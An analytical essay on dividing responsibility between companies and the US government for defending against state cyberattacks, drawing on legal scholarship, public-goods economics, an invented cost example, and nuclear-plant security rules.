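# Private and Public Responsibility for Defending Companies Against State Cyberattacks

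## Who attacks companies and who defends them now

A cyberattack on a company is an attempt to get into its computers or disable them, usually to steal information, extort money or stop the business from working. Criminals are behind most of these attacks, but foreign governments are behind some, which raises the question of how much of the defence is the company's responsibility and how much is its government's. In the United States, private firms run most of the banks, pipelines, power lines and data networks, so the answer determines who protects a large part of what the country depends on. Writers often put the private share at 85 or 90 percent, but Rosenzweig points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution that nobody can produce an authoritative source for the number, so "most" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

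### The attackers

State attackers are a foreign government's own hackers or its proxies, meaning outside people or groups that it pays or directs. North Korea's 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures was a state attack. In a case involving proxies, US prosecutors in March 2017 charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing two criminal hackers in a theft of data from Yahoo that affected some 500 million accounts. According to the prosecutors, one of the hackers also used the access to make money for himself.

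Tolerated criminals don't take orders from their government, which could stop them but leaves them alone, typically because they rob foreigners. The usual example is the gang whose ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) led Colonial Pipeline to halt fuel deliveries in 2021. Ordinary criminals live where the police would arrest them if they could find them.

The lines between these groups are blurry, and some governments prefer it that way. *The Public Sector's Responsibility to the Private Sector* (Coley, 2020) describes Russian criminal organisations carrying out attacks for the state so that Moscow can deny involvement. The paper's evidence is thin, because the source it cites is about a Russian company's social media advertisements rather than break-ins, but the Yahoo indictment describes much the same arrangement.

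A company in the middle of an attack has little chance of telling what kind of attacker it faces. Attackers often work through machines they have already taken over, so the trail leads first to another victim, as Jason Smith of the National War College explains in an article for the Modern War Institute. The break-in itself is also weak evidence. Keith Alexander, a retired general who directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and was the first head of US Cyber Command, told Congress that the access a thief uses to copy data can also be used to destroy it (Alexander (2017), in *A Borderless Battle*). A state can also make its attack look like an ordinary crime. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, just as criminal ransomware does, and the US government didn't publicly blame North Korea until December, seven months later. Any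 rule under which the government defends companies against states, and companies defend themselves against criminals, therefore has to work when nobody knows which of the two is attacking.

### Five jobs

Defending a company includes at least five different jobs, and the 2017 attack on the shipping company Maersk involved all of them. Maersk was one of many victims of NotPetya, malicious software that began spreading around the world that June and disrupted the company's terminals, ports and ships.

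Hardening means making systems difficult to break into and quick to restore by fixing known flaws, limiting who can log in and keeping backups. Maersk was responsible for doing this itself. Warning means telling a possible victim about an attack that is coming or has already hit somebody else. Maersk hesitated to report what had happened, but it had a long relationship with the US Coast Guard and told it about the attack. The Coast Guard then alerted other ports and shippers. Emergency help is what outsiders do for the victim during and just after the attack. Maersk needed the Coast Guard's legal authority to get terminals and ships working again quickly.

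The fourth job is attribution and punishment. Attribution means establishing and stating who carried out the attack, and punishment can be an indictment, sanctions or a counterattack. The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The last job is paying for the damage, which for Maersk came to at least $200 million after NotPetya.

These jobs require different powers. A company can install its own software updates, but it cannot impose sanctions on Russia. An answer that is right for one job may make no sense for another, and much of the public debate goes wrong by treating them as one job.

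### What the federal agencies do

Before 2016, American officials tried to divide the work between departments. By one count, they needed 75 drafts to agree on a single slide, known as the bubble chart. According to Alexander, it assigned investigation and enforcement to the Justice Department, protection to the Department of Homeland Security, and national defence to the Defense Department. In 2017 Alexander judged that the agencies had never fully put the chart into practice and still seemed confused about where protection stopped and national defence began.

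Four agencies matter most to a private company. Congress set up the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inside Homeland Security in 2018. CISA publishes warnings about flaws and attackers, scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that ask it to, and can help a victim find and remove an intruder. It mostly advises, and has little general power to order a company to fix anything. The FBI treats attacks as crimes. Its agents collect evidence, try to identify the culprits and tell companies when they are on a target list.

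The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an attack from the attackers' own communications. It works directly with defence contractors, while most other firms get its information through published advisories or another agency. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, can break into and disrupt an attacker's machines abroad. No company may lawfully do this, and a company cannot order Cyber Command to do it on its behalf.

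President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in July 2016, set out how these roles work together in an emergency. The FBI leads the "threat response", which means pursuing the attacker. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means giving the victim technical help. The intelligence agencies support both. A private business remains responsible for keeping itself running. For a "significant cyber incident", one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a joint coordination group. CISA's draft of a new national response plan, published in December 2024, still followed this division.

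The Pentagon's threshold for stepping in is high. Its 2015 cyber strategy promised to defend the country against cyberattacks of "significant consequence", giving as examples loss of life, serious property damage, serious harm to foreign policy and serious economic impact. Stealing one firm's designs would rarely qualify. The wording changed in 2018. According to Coley, the Pentagon's aims that year included protecting critical infrastructure from hacking that could cause a significant cyber incident, whether through a single attack or a campaign of smaller ones. The mention of campaigns matters because many small thefts can add up to a large loss even if none of them meets the threshold alone.

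That same year the Pentagon also committed to what it called forward defence, which Reiber (2024) describes as stopping threats before they reach their targets, and the White House loosened the rules for offensive operations. Alexander (2018) had complained in *Cyber Warfare Today* in April that Cyber Command lacked clear authority to act, but by the autumn that complaint was partly out of date. These changes made the military more active abroad but did not put soldiers on company networks or change who defended them at home.

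### How companies came to do government work

In *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Texas Law Review, 2017), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that the United States had "backed into" a system in which companies do work that resembles a state's, while the government sometimes acts like one more customer in the market. In ordinary privatisation, officials decide which tasks to contract out and then supervise the contractor, but these companies chose their own tasks and were not bound by a contract. The article examines four functions.

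Taking down botnets came first. A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, without the owners' knowledge, to send spam or steal banking passwords. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet, arguing among other things that they had broken into computers illegally and infringed Microsoft's trademarks. A judge let the company start shutting down the internet addresses the operators used to send commands. The government carried out its first takedown more than a year later, using similar tactics. Microsoft and several banks watched the Citadel botnet for six months before they spoke to the FBI about it. The Citadel takedown, in 2013, was Microsoft's seventh and its first with the bureau. Private takedowns can also harm legitimate users, some four million of whom were reportedly knocked offline by one in 2014.

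The government has reasons to want some software flaws left unfixed. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired. Makers pay outside researchers to report such flaws, and Google paid out more than $2 million in 2015. But spies and criminals want them too, and RAND researchers cited in Eichensehr's *Texas Law Review* article estimated that a seller could get 10 to 100 times as much on the black and grey markets. The NSA was among the buyers and budgeted $25.1 million for secret purchases in 2013. The agency has said it discloses more than 91 percent of the flaws that go through its internal review.

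That percentage offers limited reassurance, because one serious flaw can do enormous harm and some flaws never enter a review. The FBI paid over $1.3 million for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then declined to submit the flaw for possible disclosure, saying it had not bought the technical details. WannaCry and NotPetya, which foreign states launched a few months after Eichensehr's article appeared, both spread with the help of an attack tool that, according to widespread press reports, had leaked from the NSA. American companies therefore had to defend themselves against foreign states using a tool that reportedly came from their own government.

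The interests of government and security firms fit together better in attribution. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report accusing a unit of the Chinese army of breaking into 141 companies over seven years. Sources close to the drafting said that the government had supplied some of the intelligence. Officials could now discuss Chinese hacking without revealing their own secrets, and within a month the national security adviser publicly called on Beijing to stop. Mandiant, until then little known outside its industry, got excellent publicity. But a firm picks its cases with customers in mind. The chief executive of FireEye, which bought Mandiant, said he would think twice before exposing an American hacking campaign. Eichensehr's later paper, *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, still favours having many accusers, partly because private attributions are often faster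 and more detailed than official ones.

Companies and the government have both changed their minds about the fourth function, defending private networks against states. A former White House official recalled that after Chinese hackers got into Google in 2010, the company called in the NSA and complained, "You were supposed to protect us from this!" The NSA's staff were astonished that anyone had thought so. A year later Alexander, then head of the NSA, suggested to leading bankers that the agency install surveillance equipment on their networks. One executive who was there said the bankers "thought he was an idiot."

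These refusals led to an arrangement in which companies defend themselves or hire somebody to do it, while the government prosecutes attackers, imposes sanctions and shares what it knows. One corporate security chief summarized the policy to Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, as "private sector, drop dead." Knake named it the "Home Depot" model, after the hardware chain's promise that you can do it and we can help.

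The FBI has sometimes helped companies by breaking into Chinese hackers' computers, copying their lists of intended victims and warning the companies on them. But when the bureau showed a group of banks the cases it was tracking, the banks were already following all but one. By 2014 a coalition of security and technology firms could remove a Chinese espionage group's software from about 43,000 installations without any police involvement. A few companies reportedly went further and tried hacking back, which means breaking into the attacker's computers to stop an attack, punish the attacker or recover what was taken. US law forbids this.

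Eichensehr offers these cases as illustrations rather than a survey, and several of the best, including the meeting with the bankers, come from unnamed sources in a journalist's book. They also involve very large companies like Microsoft, which can run its own botnet investigation in a way that a regional water company cannot. Still, the documented cases alone support the central finding well, along with the worry attached to it. Eichensehr calls the current match between corporate and public interests a "fortuity" because the companies do public work for as long as it benefits them, and nobody has the power to make them continue.

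### The bomber and the locked door

Critics of this arrangement often use a comparison that goes back at least to a speech that Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, gave to the American Bar Association around 2010. Clarke said that leaving companies to defend themselves was like telling U.S. Steel that an air assault was on its way to Pittsburgh and that it should buy fighter jets and antiaircraft guns (reported in Magnuson, *Pentagon criticized for not doing more to protect homeland from cyberattacks*). In another talk, reported by the Naval Postgraduate School, Clarke complained that the companies that run the pipelines and the stock market were told only "You're on your own," while Cyber Command guarded the military's networks and Homeland Security guarded the civilian government's.

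Alexander gave the comparison its best-known form in 2018, arguing that we expect the retailer Target to protect its warehouses from thieves with fences and guards, but not to put surface-to-air missiles on the roof in case a Russian bomber comes over. Yet the country expects every firm to defend itself against foreign states in cyberspace, which Alexander called "a policy designed to fail." Alexander was by then running a cybersecurity company and Clarke worked for a consultancy, so neither was disinterested. But the argument does not depend on them, and the ban on hacking back makes it stronger. Smith, in the Modern War Institute article, appeals to the social contract, under which citizens give up the right to take revenge and the state protects them in return. A government that forbids a company to strike back at its attacker, and does not strike back itself, benefits from that contract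 without providing the protection it owes.

The reply is that a cyberattack happens on the company's own network, where the government is not present. A bomber crosses airspace that the government patrols, and a warehouse manager can do little about it. A hacker comes in through the company's server, often by using a flaw the company could have fixed or a password an employee gave away. The owner decides what runs on that network, who may enter it and what gets repaired first. Alexander himself told Congress that "we can't see" other nations attacking, CyberScoop reported. Even if the government could see an attack, it might respond too late. *The challenge of providing a common defense in cyberspace*, a 2018 opinion piece in Nextgov, says that attacks move too fast for officials to step in, and that privacy law, legal authority and budgets all hold them back.

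To see more, the government would need to keep officials or their equipment inside private networks all the time. The bankers refused that, and Alexander also rejected it in his 2018 testimony, in the same pages as the bomber comparison. Companies also have a less flattering reason to like the air-defence comparison. As Smith observes, they would rather have the government deter attackers than pay for expensive defences themselves, and industry has fought hard against rules that would make them pay.

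Both arguments are good, largely because they are about different jobs. Hardly anyone disputes that the state should handle counterattack and punishment, for which the bomber comparison is a strong case, and Alexander concedes with his fences that owners should handle routine hardening, for which the locked door is a strong case. The bomber comparison fails between these two jobs, because routine protection and military defense partly overlap in a computer network. An update that keeps out a thief will also keep out a foreign army, until the army uses a flaw that nobody else knows about. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much protection a company must have before that point, or who pays for the protection needed only against states.

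## Deciding which parts of defence are a public good

The usual economic case for making the government responsible is that cybersecurity, like national defence, is a public good. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who haven't paid. An army that protects one household from invasion also protects the neighbours, at no extra cost and whether or not they paid their taxes. A pair of shoes is a private good, because only one person can wear it at a time and the shop can keep it until somebody pays.

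In the 2011 Hoover essay, Rosenzweig gives two reasons why markets supply public goods badly. Free riders refuse to contribute because they expect to benefit anyway. Others are willing to pay their share but don't, because they doubt that enough people will join them. Economists call this the assurance problem. A government can overcome both problems by taxing everyone, so classifying part of a company's cyber defence as a public good is a strong argument for the government to pay for it.

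Rosenzweig uses the two tests to classify different parts of cybersecurity separately. Firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, are private goods like shoes. A secure network with restricted membership is a "club good" like a cinema, where customers don't get in each other's way but the owner can turn people away. The early internet was a common-pool resource like a fishing ground, open to all but at risk of overuse. He classes only information about threats and flaws as a public good, like national defence.

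### Testing the five jobs

Hardening is mostly a private good. A firewall filtering one company's traffic doesn't protect other companies, and its seller can refuse to supply a company that doesn't pay. Similarly, an engineer's work repairing one firm's backups doesn't repair another's. Software updates are only partly an exception. Once the maker has written a fix, a million customers can use it as easily as one, but the work of installing it and checking that nothing else breaks is still private to each customer.

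Warnings easily pass the first test, because telling a second company how an attacker works takes nothing away from the first, except perhaps a competitive edge. *Regulating Cyber-Security* (Sales, 2013) credits that exception to two other legal scholars. The second test is harder to pass. Rosenzweig counts threat information as open to everyone because anybody can use it once it is available, but its owner chooses whether to make it available. Security firms sell reports to subscribers, and governments classify what their spies learn. A warning is a club good until its owner publishes it, and publishing it also alerts the attacker, who may then change methods. Rosenzweig explains Google's appeal to the NSA in 2010 as a search for a public good. This is only partly right, because Google also wanted help finding weaknesses in its own hardware and software, a kind of service that consultants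 sell.

Emergency help fits the definition of a public good poorly, because the provider can refuse it and can help only so many victims at once. South Korea's internet security agency set up a "Cyber Emergency Shelter" for small and mid-sized businesses, many of which could not afford strong defences. The shelter was a large bank of servers, with expert staff and spare bandwidth, that could absorb the floods of junk traffic attackers use to knock a website offline. Businesses that qualified and registered could send their incoming traffic through it free of charge during an attack. The shelter isn't a public good by Rosenzweig's own definition, although he presents it as one, like policing, that is available to all if it is large enough. The agency can turn away a business that hasn't registered, and the shelter can fill up. The Korean government may have had excellent reasons for giving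 away this club good, but they were about what small firms could afford. A team of experts rebuilding a victim's network is even scarcer, because it can't rebuild another victim's at the same time, and a foreign state may well attack many companies at once.

Deterring a foreign state comes closest to passing both tests. If the threat of sanctions or a counterattack persuades a government to stop stealing from American manufacturers, every manufacturer is safer, including those that lobbied against the policy. Adding another manufacturer doesn't reduce the protection the others receive. But deterrence doesn't fully pass either test. The US government could threaten to retaliate only for attacks on power stations, which would leave film studios unprotected, and investigators working on one case aren't available for another.

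Protection that nobody can be excluded from also has a drawback, because nobody can opt out of it. *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center's Hayek Program, questions the textbook assumption that defence provided by the state is always a "good" and never a "bad". If a counterattack provokes reprisals against American companies, those that never wanted it will suffer along with the rest.

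Compensation for damage fails both tests for a public good. A dollar paid to one victim can't go to another, and insurers can refuse anyone who hasn't paid the premium. Any case for spending public money on compensation therefore needs a different justification, such as losses too large for insurers to bear.

### Costs that fall on other people

Hardening is a private good under this test, but it isn't only the company's concern, because a private good can still have large effects on people who neither buy nor sell it. Economists call these effects externalities, and most of Sales's argument is about them. An attack that shuts down a power plant costs the utility some revenue, but it also harms hospital patients and factories further down the supply chain. Many of them have no contract with the utility and no practical way to pay it to be more careful.

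Sales compares this with pollution. A factory that keeps all the profit from production but bears only part of the cost of its smoke will produce too much smoke, and a company that bears only part of the cost of a break-in will tolerate too much risk. In his example, an attack has an expected cost of $1 million to the target and $10 million to everyone else. Preventing it would be worth up to $11 million to society, but the company has no reason to spend more than $1 million.

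Security can also benefit outsiders who pay nothing. If Pepsi keeps a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) out of its network, it won't pass the worm on to Coke. Pepsi couldn't protect Coke in this way and leave out Snapple. Sales concludes that the defences are, in a sense, public goods. It seems clearer to say that Pepsi's defences are private and have a public good as a by-product. Pepsi benefits greatly from its own security, so it will buy a good deal of it without any help. But there may be no single company with enough at stake to pay for deterrence.

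How much a cyberattack harms outsiders depends heavily on which company is attacked. Sales points out that when an online bookshop goes down, its customers can buy the book somewhere else. Electricity customers usually have no other supplier during an outage, and they can't punish the utility by switching to a rival afterwards. He therefore expects utilities to underinvest in security more than retailers do, and cites a study in which power companies took an average of 331 days to install security fixes on their control systems. Many also left the manufacturer's default passwords in place. Harm to outsiders can't fully explain the unchanged passwords, because changing a password takes almost no effort and protects the utility too.

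None of this shows that companies in general spend too little. Sales concedes there is very little data, and the internet engineer Bill Woodcock argues in Computer Weekly's *Private sector over-investing against nation-state attacks* (2018) that they spend too much.

### Two measures and one operation

An invented example helps to separate what is worth buying from who should run it. Suppose a foreign state wants to steal a manufacturer's designs. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and the country as a whole, including the company, $5 billion. The company can buy Measure A and then add Measure B.

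| Invented figures | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Company's gain | Country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | $20 million | falls from 20% to 10% | $100 million | $500 million |
| Measure B | a further $150 million | falls from 10% to 4% | $60 million | $300 million |

The gain from each measure is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss. Measure A removes ten percentage points of risk from a $1 billion loss, which is worth $100 million a year to the company on average, so the company buys it without being asked. Measure B removes another six points, which is worth $60 million to the company but costs $150 million, so managers doing their job properly refuse it. Yet Measure B is worth $300 million to the country, twice its cost.

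Measure B would cost the company $90 million more than the company expects to gain from it. The government could pay the company that difference, and the rest of the country, which would avoid $240 million in expected losses, would still come out $150 million ahead. Or the government could order the company to buy Measure B, and the owners would bear the $90 million themselves. The network would be equally well protected either way, and no government employee would have to work on it.

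Sales observes that a company usually knows its own systems and their weak points better than any outsider does, while intelligence agencies know more about the tools that foreign governments use. The government could therefore subsidise a company's defence with intelligence as well as cash or a tax credit. Sales also considers protecting the company from lawsuits, but notes that the people injured by its carelessness would then be paying for the subsidy.

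The case for Measure B depends on the $5 billion estimate. If a theft would cost the country $2.5 billion, Measure B is worth exactly what it costs, and below that the country should refuse it too. Sales argues more generally that the ideal number of successful attacks isn't zero, because preventing the last few would cost more than they do. Nobody can look up the national cost of a stolen design, and a company that wants the subsidy has reason to exaggerate that cost and understate its own gain. Promising to compensate the company after a theft would be worse than a subsidy, because it would shrink the $1 billion loss that gives the company a reason to buy Measure A.

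Now suppose the same attacker is targeting 40 companies. An operation to break into the attacker's computers abroad and disable them would cost $200 million and be worth $10 million to each company. The total gain would be $400 million, again twice the cost, but the market would not provide the operation, because no company would gain more than 5 percent of what it cost. Even the company that refused Measure B would have gained 40 percent of that measure's price.

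If 40 companies split the bill equally, each would pay $5 million, less than it would gain. But each would do better still by letting the other 39 pay, because disabling the attacker's machines also protects a company that didn't contribute. Even a company willing to pay its share has to trust that at least 19 others will too, since with fewer than 20 contributors each would pay more than it gained.

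The government has two separate reasons to step in. The operation is a public good, so taxes should pay for it, and only the government may lawfully carry it out. Even if the 40 companies raised the money themselves, US law would forbid them from hacking back. For Measure B, the harm to outsiders may justify public funding or a government order, but the company can do the work itself.

### The city wall

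How defenders' efforts combine determines what a government should do about free riding. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out three cases in 1983, and *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian 2004) applied them to computer systems, illustrating them with a city that defends itself behind a wall. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest link case, the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the wall's height there. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

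Cyber defence can depend on total effort, the weakest link or the best shot. Cleaning up a botnet is roughly a matter of total effort, since each disinfected machine weakens it a little. Companies with connected networks are closer to the weakest-link case, because an intruder who gets in through a careless supplier can move on to its customers. Finding and fixing a software flaw depends on the best shot, because once there is one good fix, a second-best one adds nothing.

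In Varian's model, each unit of effort costs a defender c, and the defender receives a value v if the system stays secure. The probability P that it stays secure rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. When P depends on the defenders' combined effort, a defender adds effort until the last unit is worth what it costs. This happens when v × P′ = c, where P′ is the amount that unit adds to P.

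Suppose a bank has the most at stake relative to its costs and wants ten units of effort in total, while a shop wants six. The bank supplies all ten, and the shop supplies none because it already has more protection than it would have paid for. Ten is still too few, because the bank ignores the shop's gain. The best total for the two together satisfies (v₁ + v₂) × P′ = c, with the work done by whichever has the lower cost. Leaving out v₂ is the same kind of omission that kept the manufacturer from buying Measure B. The bank may also be the wrong defender to do the work, because the shop could have lower costs even if the bank has more to lose.

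When security depends on the weakest link, a defender has less reason to slack off, because its own protection falls too. Varian finds that if all the defenders are alike, the effort each chooses for itself can also be best for the group. If they differ, the least motivated one sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more. Defenders can also get stuck at a low level because each expects little from the others. Adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include one for whom security is expensive. Adding members helps when security depends on total effort, since a larger group is more likely to include one that can provide it cheaply.

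In Varian's model, the best-shot case has much the same outcome as the total-effort case, with one defender acting and the others free riding. Hirshleifer expected free riding to be worst in the best-shot case and mildest in the weakest-link case. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which participants moved in turn, and the results strongly supported it. The participants weren't companies, so the results are better evidence for the ranking of the cases than for how much any company would contribute.

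When security depends on the weakest link, extra government money for the best-defended company is wasted. It is more useful to help the laggards or set a minimum standard, which Varian finds can work through a legal duty of care. When security depends on the best shot, it makes sense for the government to pay one capable organisation and spread the results. Deterrence is mostly a best-shot problem, since one credible threat from the US government may be enough, while complaints to Beijing from forty companies don't add up to a credible threat.

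Varian also adds an attacker who chooses how hard to try. If the defender has more to gain relative to its costs than the attacker does, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has more to gain relative to its costs, the defender has to spend to its limit and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. A company whose designs a foreign intelligence service badly wants could easily be in the second position. More hardening won't change that, but raising the attacker's costs might, and most of the legal ways to do that to a foreign state are available only to governments.

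### Guards and burglar alarms

The economist David Henderson thinks it is mostly a mistake to discuss companies' cyberdefence as a public good. In April 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that infrastructure companies should have to meet a high standard of protection, with the whole country paying for it as it pays for the military. Henderson replied on Econlib that foreign hackers trying to enter a company's network don't differ in principle from thieves trying to enter its building, and that the guards companies hire against thieves are not a public good. In his view, if the NSA can do the job more cheaply, it could offer its protection to companies that agreed to have it, but the lower cost wouldn't make that protection a public good. When a reader objected that national security is the standard example of a public good, Henderson answered that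 food isn't a public good just because soldiers need it.

That answer is right, and it defeats any argument that goes straight from "this matters for national security" to "taxpayers should buy it". The comparison with guards is less convincing. Another reader, Daniel Kuehn, pointed out that the police are a public response to burglary. Arresting a burglar protects the whole street, not only the building a guard watches. Nobody is going to arrest a foreign intelligence service, so deterrence has to take the place of arrests. The comparison also depends on the building's owner bearing most of the loss. An owner who bore only a fifth of it, like the manufacturer in the invented example, would hire too few guards.

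Kuehn proposed writing security requirements into defence contractors' government contracts, so that the government pays for the security as a customer, through the contract price. Henderson agreed, but this method doesn't cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

Rosenzweig warns that a firewall, like a burglar alarm, may only send the attacker to someone else. Sales is more optimistic, because attackers can't use a well-defended computer against others. They have different attackers in mind. A criminal who will take anybody's money moves on to an easier victim, while a state that wants one particular design has fewer alternative targets, though it may find something just as good at a rival firm or a supplier.

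A subsidy may not be worthwhile if it diverts thefts to other companies. If every theft that Measure B prevented happened at a rival instead, and cost the country the same $5 billion, the country would spend $150 million a year without reducing its losses. With the invented figures, Measure B is worth its cost only if fewer than half of the prevented thefts happen elsewhere. This favours raising standards across a group of likely targets over paying for one company's defences at a time. Diversion can also lead companies to spend too much on defence, rather than too little. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) cites earlier work by Acemoglu and colleagues in which private defenders overinvest because each gains by pushing attackers towards the others.

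In Lillethun and Sharma's own model, an attacker and a defender each choose how much to spend on a system. The higher spender wins, and both lose what they spent. When the defender has more at stake relative to its costs, private companies spend too little because they ignore losses that spread to connected networks, and a central authority improves matters. But when the attacker has more at stake, or there are many ways in, a central authority can make things worse. It spends more because it counts everybody's losses, the attacker responds by spending more too, and the extra money buys little protection. The model is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it shows a weakness in the invented example, which assumes the attacker would try no harder after the company bought Measure B.

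Governments also fail in more ordinary ways. Rosenzweig worries that subsidies and rules will go to whoever lobbies best, and that the technology will be out of date by the time officials finish consulting on a rule. Sales quotes Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, on the futility of replacing "a predictable market failure with an equally predictable government failure." The government's record was poor even on information, the clearest candidate for public supply. In a survey published in 2010 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, only 27 percent of private-sector respondents said they were getting timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent. Rosenzweig blames secrecy and a preference for accurate alerts over fast ones, but accepts that the preference may be right because the government would lose credibility if it raised false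 alarms.

How much these failures matter depends on who would do the job otherwise. The prospect of government failure is a strong reason to leave hardening to companies, which could manage their own firewalls better than officials who do it badly. It is a weaker reason to keep the government out of deterring foreign states, because no private body could take over that job. Rosenzweig recommends that the government promote information sharing and otherwise "first, do no harm", but this is too narrow given his own analysis, which puts national defence in the same category as threat information.

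### Who covers the $90 million

According to the Internet Security Alliance's *Cybersecurity Demands a Collective Defense Model*, Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told a Homeland Security conference in 2018 that companies pay for a commercial level of security suited to their needs, while the government pays for a higher, national-security level, and that the two sides had to find a way to "fill this economic delta." In the invented example, Measure A is the commercial level, and A and B together are the national-security level. The delta could be either the $150 million that Measure B costs or the $90 million that the company is short. If the government paid the full $150 million, it would give the owners $60 million of protection for free.

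The Alliance, an industry lobby, argues that the government is responsible for filling the gap and should do it through incentives, a conclusion that suits its members. It says the government's own National Infrastructure Protection Plan clearly marks where a company's responsibility ends. The executive summary of the 2013 plan, on the website of the emergency agency FEMA, is more modest. It describes encouraging industry to "go beyond what is in their commercial interest" through partnership, and mentions timely information as something the government can offer. This falls well short of a promise to pay for companies' extra spending.

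The arithmetic shows that somebody should buy Measure B, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Sales describes the effects on outsiders in two ways. A badly defended company is like a polluter that leaves other people with the cost, for which the standard remedy is to make the polluter pay, while a well-defended company gives other people a free benefit, for which the standard remedy is a subsidy. Both descriptions fit the same $240 million, so choosing between them means deciding what the company owed the rest of the country to begin with.

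Sales proposes that every company should pay for modest defences that stop attackers of low or medium skill, and that the government should be responsible for defending utilities and other sensitive firms against foreign militaries. This reverses the usual arrangement for burglary, where the state provides basic protection and owners add alarms and guards if they want them. The split is attractive, but the two layers are hard to separate on a real network, and the proposal does not consider how a company came to need government protection. A foreign military would want to be able to switch off a city's electricity whoever owned the power company. But if the company connected its controls to the internet to save on staff, it created some of the risk itself and has a much weaker claim to taxpayers' help with that part.

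## Setting how far a company must protect itself

American law already draws a line for nuclear power much like the one Sales proposes. A rule from 1967 excuses the owner of a reactor from building defences against foreign enemies, and rules dating from 1979 describe the attackers the owner's guards must be able to beat. Most other industries have no rule this definite, and a company often learns how much protection it should have had only after a break-in, from a regulator, a court or an official inquiry.

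### Enemies of the United States

Early in 1966 the Florida Power & Light Company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident acting without a lawyer, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He worried less about an attack in 1967 than about one between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to be running the plant. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to consider the question.

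While the case was going on, the Commission made its refusal a general rule. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), keeps that rule as section 50.13 of its regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). A licence applicant need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person." A second NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, repeats the exemption for newer kinds of licence.

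Siegel challenged both the permits and the rule in a federal appeals court and lost. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), records the Commission's reasons for the exemption. The Commission said that a civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand the attack. The military had traditionally dealt with that danger, so all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was also secret, so a public licensing hearing was a bad place to discuss it. The Commission added that an enemy might attack any vital industrial plant, not just a reactor, and that the risk was "shared by the nation as a whole."

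The judges agreed that Congress had expected an applicant to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity," but not against "whatever destructive forces a foreign enemy might be able to direct against it."

That is a good statement of the bomber argument, but the ruling gives companies less than it may seem to. The court held only that Congress had left the choice to the Commission, which could presumably have chosen differently. The exemption covers only what an applicant must build to get a licence. It doesn't guarantee that the military will protect the plant, or excuse the owner from measures needed for other purposes. The Commission pointed out that a reactor's massive containment, built to protect the public from accidents, might also help in an attack.

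### The attacker the guards must beat

A design basis threat is the strongest attacker that a rule requires a private operator to be able to withstand. Nuclear plants have had one since 1979, according to the NRC's public guide. Owners must design their physical security around the threats listed in section 73.1 of the regulations, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*. For sabotage, these include an armed assault from outside, an insider, truck bombs, bombs carried by boat and "a cyber attack".

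The present version dates from the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which made permanent a set of orders issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It requires plants to prepare for attackers willing to die, who may come through several entry points at once. The public text describes the attackers' equipment only in general terms, such as explosives and incapacitating agents. It omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the possible size of vehicle bombs. Those details are in documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read.

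To decide how strong this attacker should be, the NRC considered what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. That depended partly on the law, because private guards can generally use only weapons available to civilians, and even the stronger ones that Congress had recently let the NRC authorise are less powerful than the military's. The NRC thought it unreasonable to require a plant to defeat an attacker whom its guards could not legally arm themselves to fight. A citizens' group had petitioned for shields around reactors to stop a jumbo jet, but the NRC left attacks from the air off its list of threats. It had said that airports and airlines were better placed to prevent them.

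Section 50.13 and the design basis threat appear to contradict each other, since a foreign government might send the kind of armed group that the guards must be able to beat. Several members of the public objected, asking whether a group like al-Qaeda was an enemy of the state or part of the design basis threat. The NRC answered that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their "identity, sponsorship, or nationality." The guards must therefore be able to beat foreign agents with rifles and a truck bomb of the expected size. An attacker with much heavier weapons is beyond the design basis threat, whether or not a government sent it. According to the NRC, the 1967 rule was mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

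Dividing the work of defense between companies and the state according to the attacker's strength is sensible, because a company under attack seldom knows who is behind it. The company can plan for its share in advance, and its security staff can respond without first identifying who sent the attackers.

The NRC refused to mark the point where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins, calling such a boundary "neither possible nor desirable." Guards facing an attacker stronger than the design basis threat should keep fighting, with less and less effect, while local police and federal agencies help with whatever resources they have. But no agency has a matching written duty to provide the defense that the guards can't. The NRC said it could not demand troops or put plant guards on the federal payroll. It didn't want to do either, because having two sets of guards under different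 commanders might make a plant less safe in an emergency.

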